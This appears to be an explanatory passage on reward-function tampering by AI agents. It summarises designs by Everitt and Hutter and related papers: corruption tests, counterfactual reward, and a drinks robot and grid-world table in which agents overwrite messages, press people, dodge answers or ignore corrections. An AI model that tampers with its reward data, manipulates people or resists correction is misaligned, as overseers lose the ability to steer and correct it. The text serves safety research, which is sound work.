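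A small simulation of the constraint had 20 states, seven possible signals and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed the maximum signal. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with a working sensor. The designers told it only two of these states, which it used to work out C from B.

Everitt and Hutter expected their agent to prefer being better informed about its utility function, since altering a signal can never make it more informative. The one-step model can't confirm this, because the agent takes no later action that could use what it learns. They listed extending the model to longer tasks as an open question.

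### Judging plans by the data from a default policy

With *counterfactual reward*, the agent scores its plan using a reward predictor trained on the data that would have arrived if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Tampering changes the data that actually arrive, but not the data used to train this predictor.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains the idea with an envelope. An agent could maximise:

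- the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago
- the one that will be in the envelope in an hour
- the one that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on

An agent with the middle instruction can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. With either of the other two, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing from its own message about what the instruction refers to. The paper proves that this construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

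In the 2018 report, the counterfactual score of a course of events h is

Σ P(d̃ | default policy, evidence so far) · RP(h | d̃),

where d̃ is a possible set of data under the default policy and RP is the reward predictor. Theorem 29 shows that the agent has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. The reason is again conservation of expected evidence, but it now applies to the planner's belief about what the default data would have been. The predictor doesn't have to share the planner's beliefs, or even be Bayesian. It could trust every message.

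Suppose the drinks robot's default policy is to leave the message alone, and the person has already typed it. If the robot reads the message, it knows what the default data are, and serving the named drink is worth 0.72. If it overwrites the message without reading it, it has to guess what the message would have been. Coffee then scores

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5,

so the robot prefers to leave the message alone by 0.22, just as an integrated robot does. The coin toss and the forged capitals that pass the corruption test are also worth only 0.5 to it.

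This preference comes from the choice of default. In the 2021 revision of their later paper, Everitt and Hutter prove, under assumptions like those for Claim 4, that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to make it more informative about its counterfactual version. An agent whose default policy produces clean data therefore wants to know what those data would be, but it has nothing to find out if the default policy produces no data. For example, if the message appears only after the robot switches on a screen, and the default policy never does so, the robot serves coffee whatever the person types. It may even switch the screen on for another reason, read "tea" and ignore it.

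Everitt and Hutter raise the same worry about relevance. The agent cannot ask for a particular kind of information and then use the answer, unless the default policy would have asked for it too. They suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge or explores at random, and decoupled data that cover situations far from those the default would reach.

The restriction also helps by removing one reason to press the person. An integrated robot would press the person to get a 99% accurate answer, but a counterfactual robot that has read the message already knows everything its score depends on. If it pressed the person instead of reading the message, it would be less sure what the message said, and its score would fall from 0.72 to about 0.65. The robot might still press someone to find out sooner what they were going to say.

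### Asking the mother or the father

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* compares standard and counterfactual agents by simulating the career example on a small grid. Money is one step north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and most steps give a reward of -0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent maximises an equal mixture of the two functions.

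The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, so the simulation counts her answer as correct. The table gives the expected reward for each agent's best policy.

| Agent's belief about the parents | Standard agent | Its reward by its own measure | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money immediately | 9.9 |
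| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope immediately | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but the answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, the agent avoids hearing an answer it already knows, because half the value of the money is more than the full value of the stethoscope. In the third, the process is unriggable, but the agent still loses more than half the available reward by asking the closer parent.

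These results come from a world with four possible environments, and the researchers supplied the counterfactual learning process. The results show how the objectives differ, but not whether an agent could learn to predict counterfactual data in a house or a city.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What the agent has to compute | Does it keep to its plans? | Reason to seek information | How it can fail |
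|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Bayesian agent | Bayesian inference over the world and R* together | Yes | Yes, if it could improve a choice | The likelihood is wrong |
| Simple corruption test | Bayesian inference in two components, plus the predictor's expected belief for every policy | Yes | Yes, but noise that convinces the predictor works as well | No policy passes, or a harmful one does |
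| Theorem 28's stricter condition | The same, checked for each course of events | Yes, if it can stay within the condition | None in advance | It can't plan to act on new data |
| Value reinforcement learning | Two distributions that agree wherever the sensor works | Not defined for more than one step | Not defined | No action passes, or the two distributions don't match |
| Counterfactual reward | A second simulation, and a predictor trained on its data | Yes | Yes, about what the default policy would have revealed | The default policy yields irrelevant data |

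None of the substitutes is clearly easier to implement. Everitt and Hutter say it is unclear whether a corruption test would be easier to build than an integrated agent. In principle, counterfactual reward needs a new simulation at every step, though approximations might reduce the computation.

Unlike an integrated agent, a counterfactual agent doesn't need its designers to supply a likelihood. It has to predict how people would update its reward function, which it can learn to do from experience if people respond in stable ways. But its predictions can be accurate even when those updates don't reflect what people want. If everyone types carelessly, for example, it will predict careless messages and act on them.

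A counterfactual agent can also ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Suppose the default is to stand still, and a person says "I meant tea" only when they see the robot pouring coffee. The robot would count the original message but not the correction.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must specify a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with the aim of letting people correct the reward function later.

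The 2021 revision proposes a compromise in which the agent uses uninfluenceable learning but plans as if its present learning process will never be replaced, so it has no reason to stop people from replacing it. If the learning starts to go wrong, they can switch to a process that always returns the current reward function. The agent still anticipates what it will learn about its goal, but people don't have to get the learning process right the first time.
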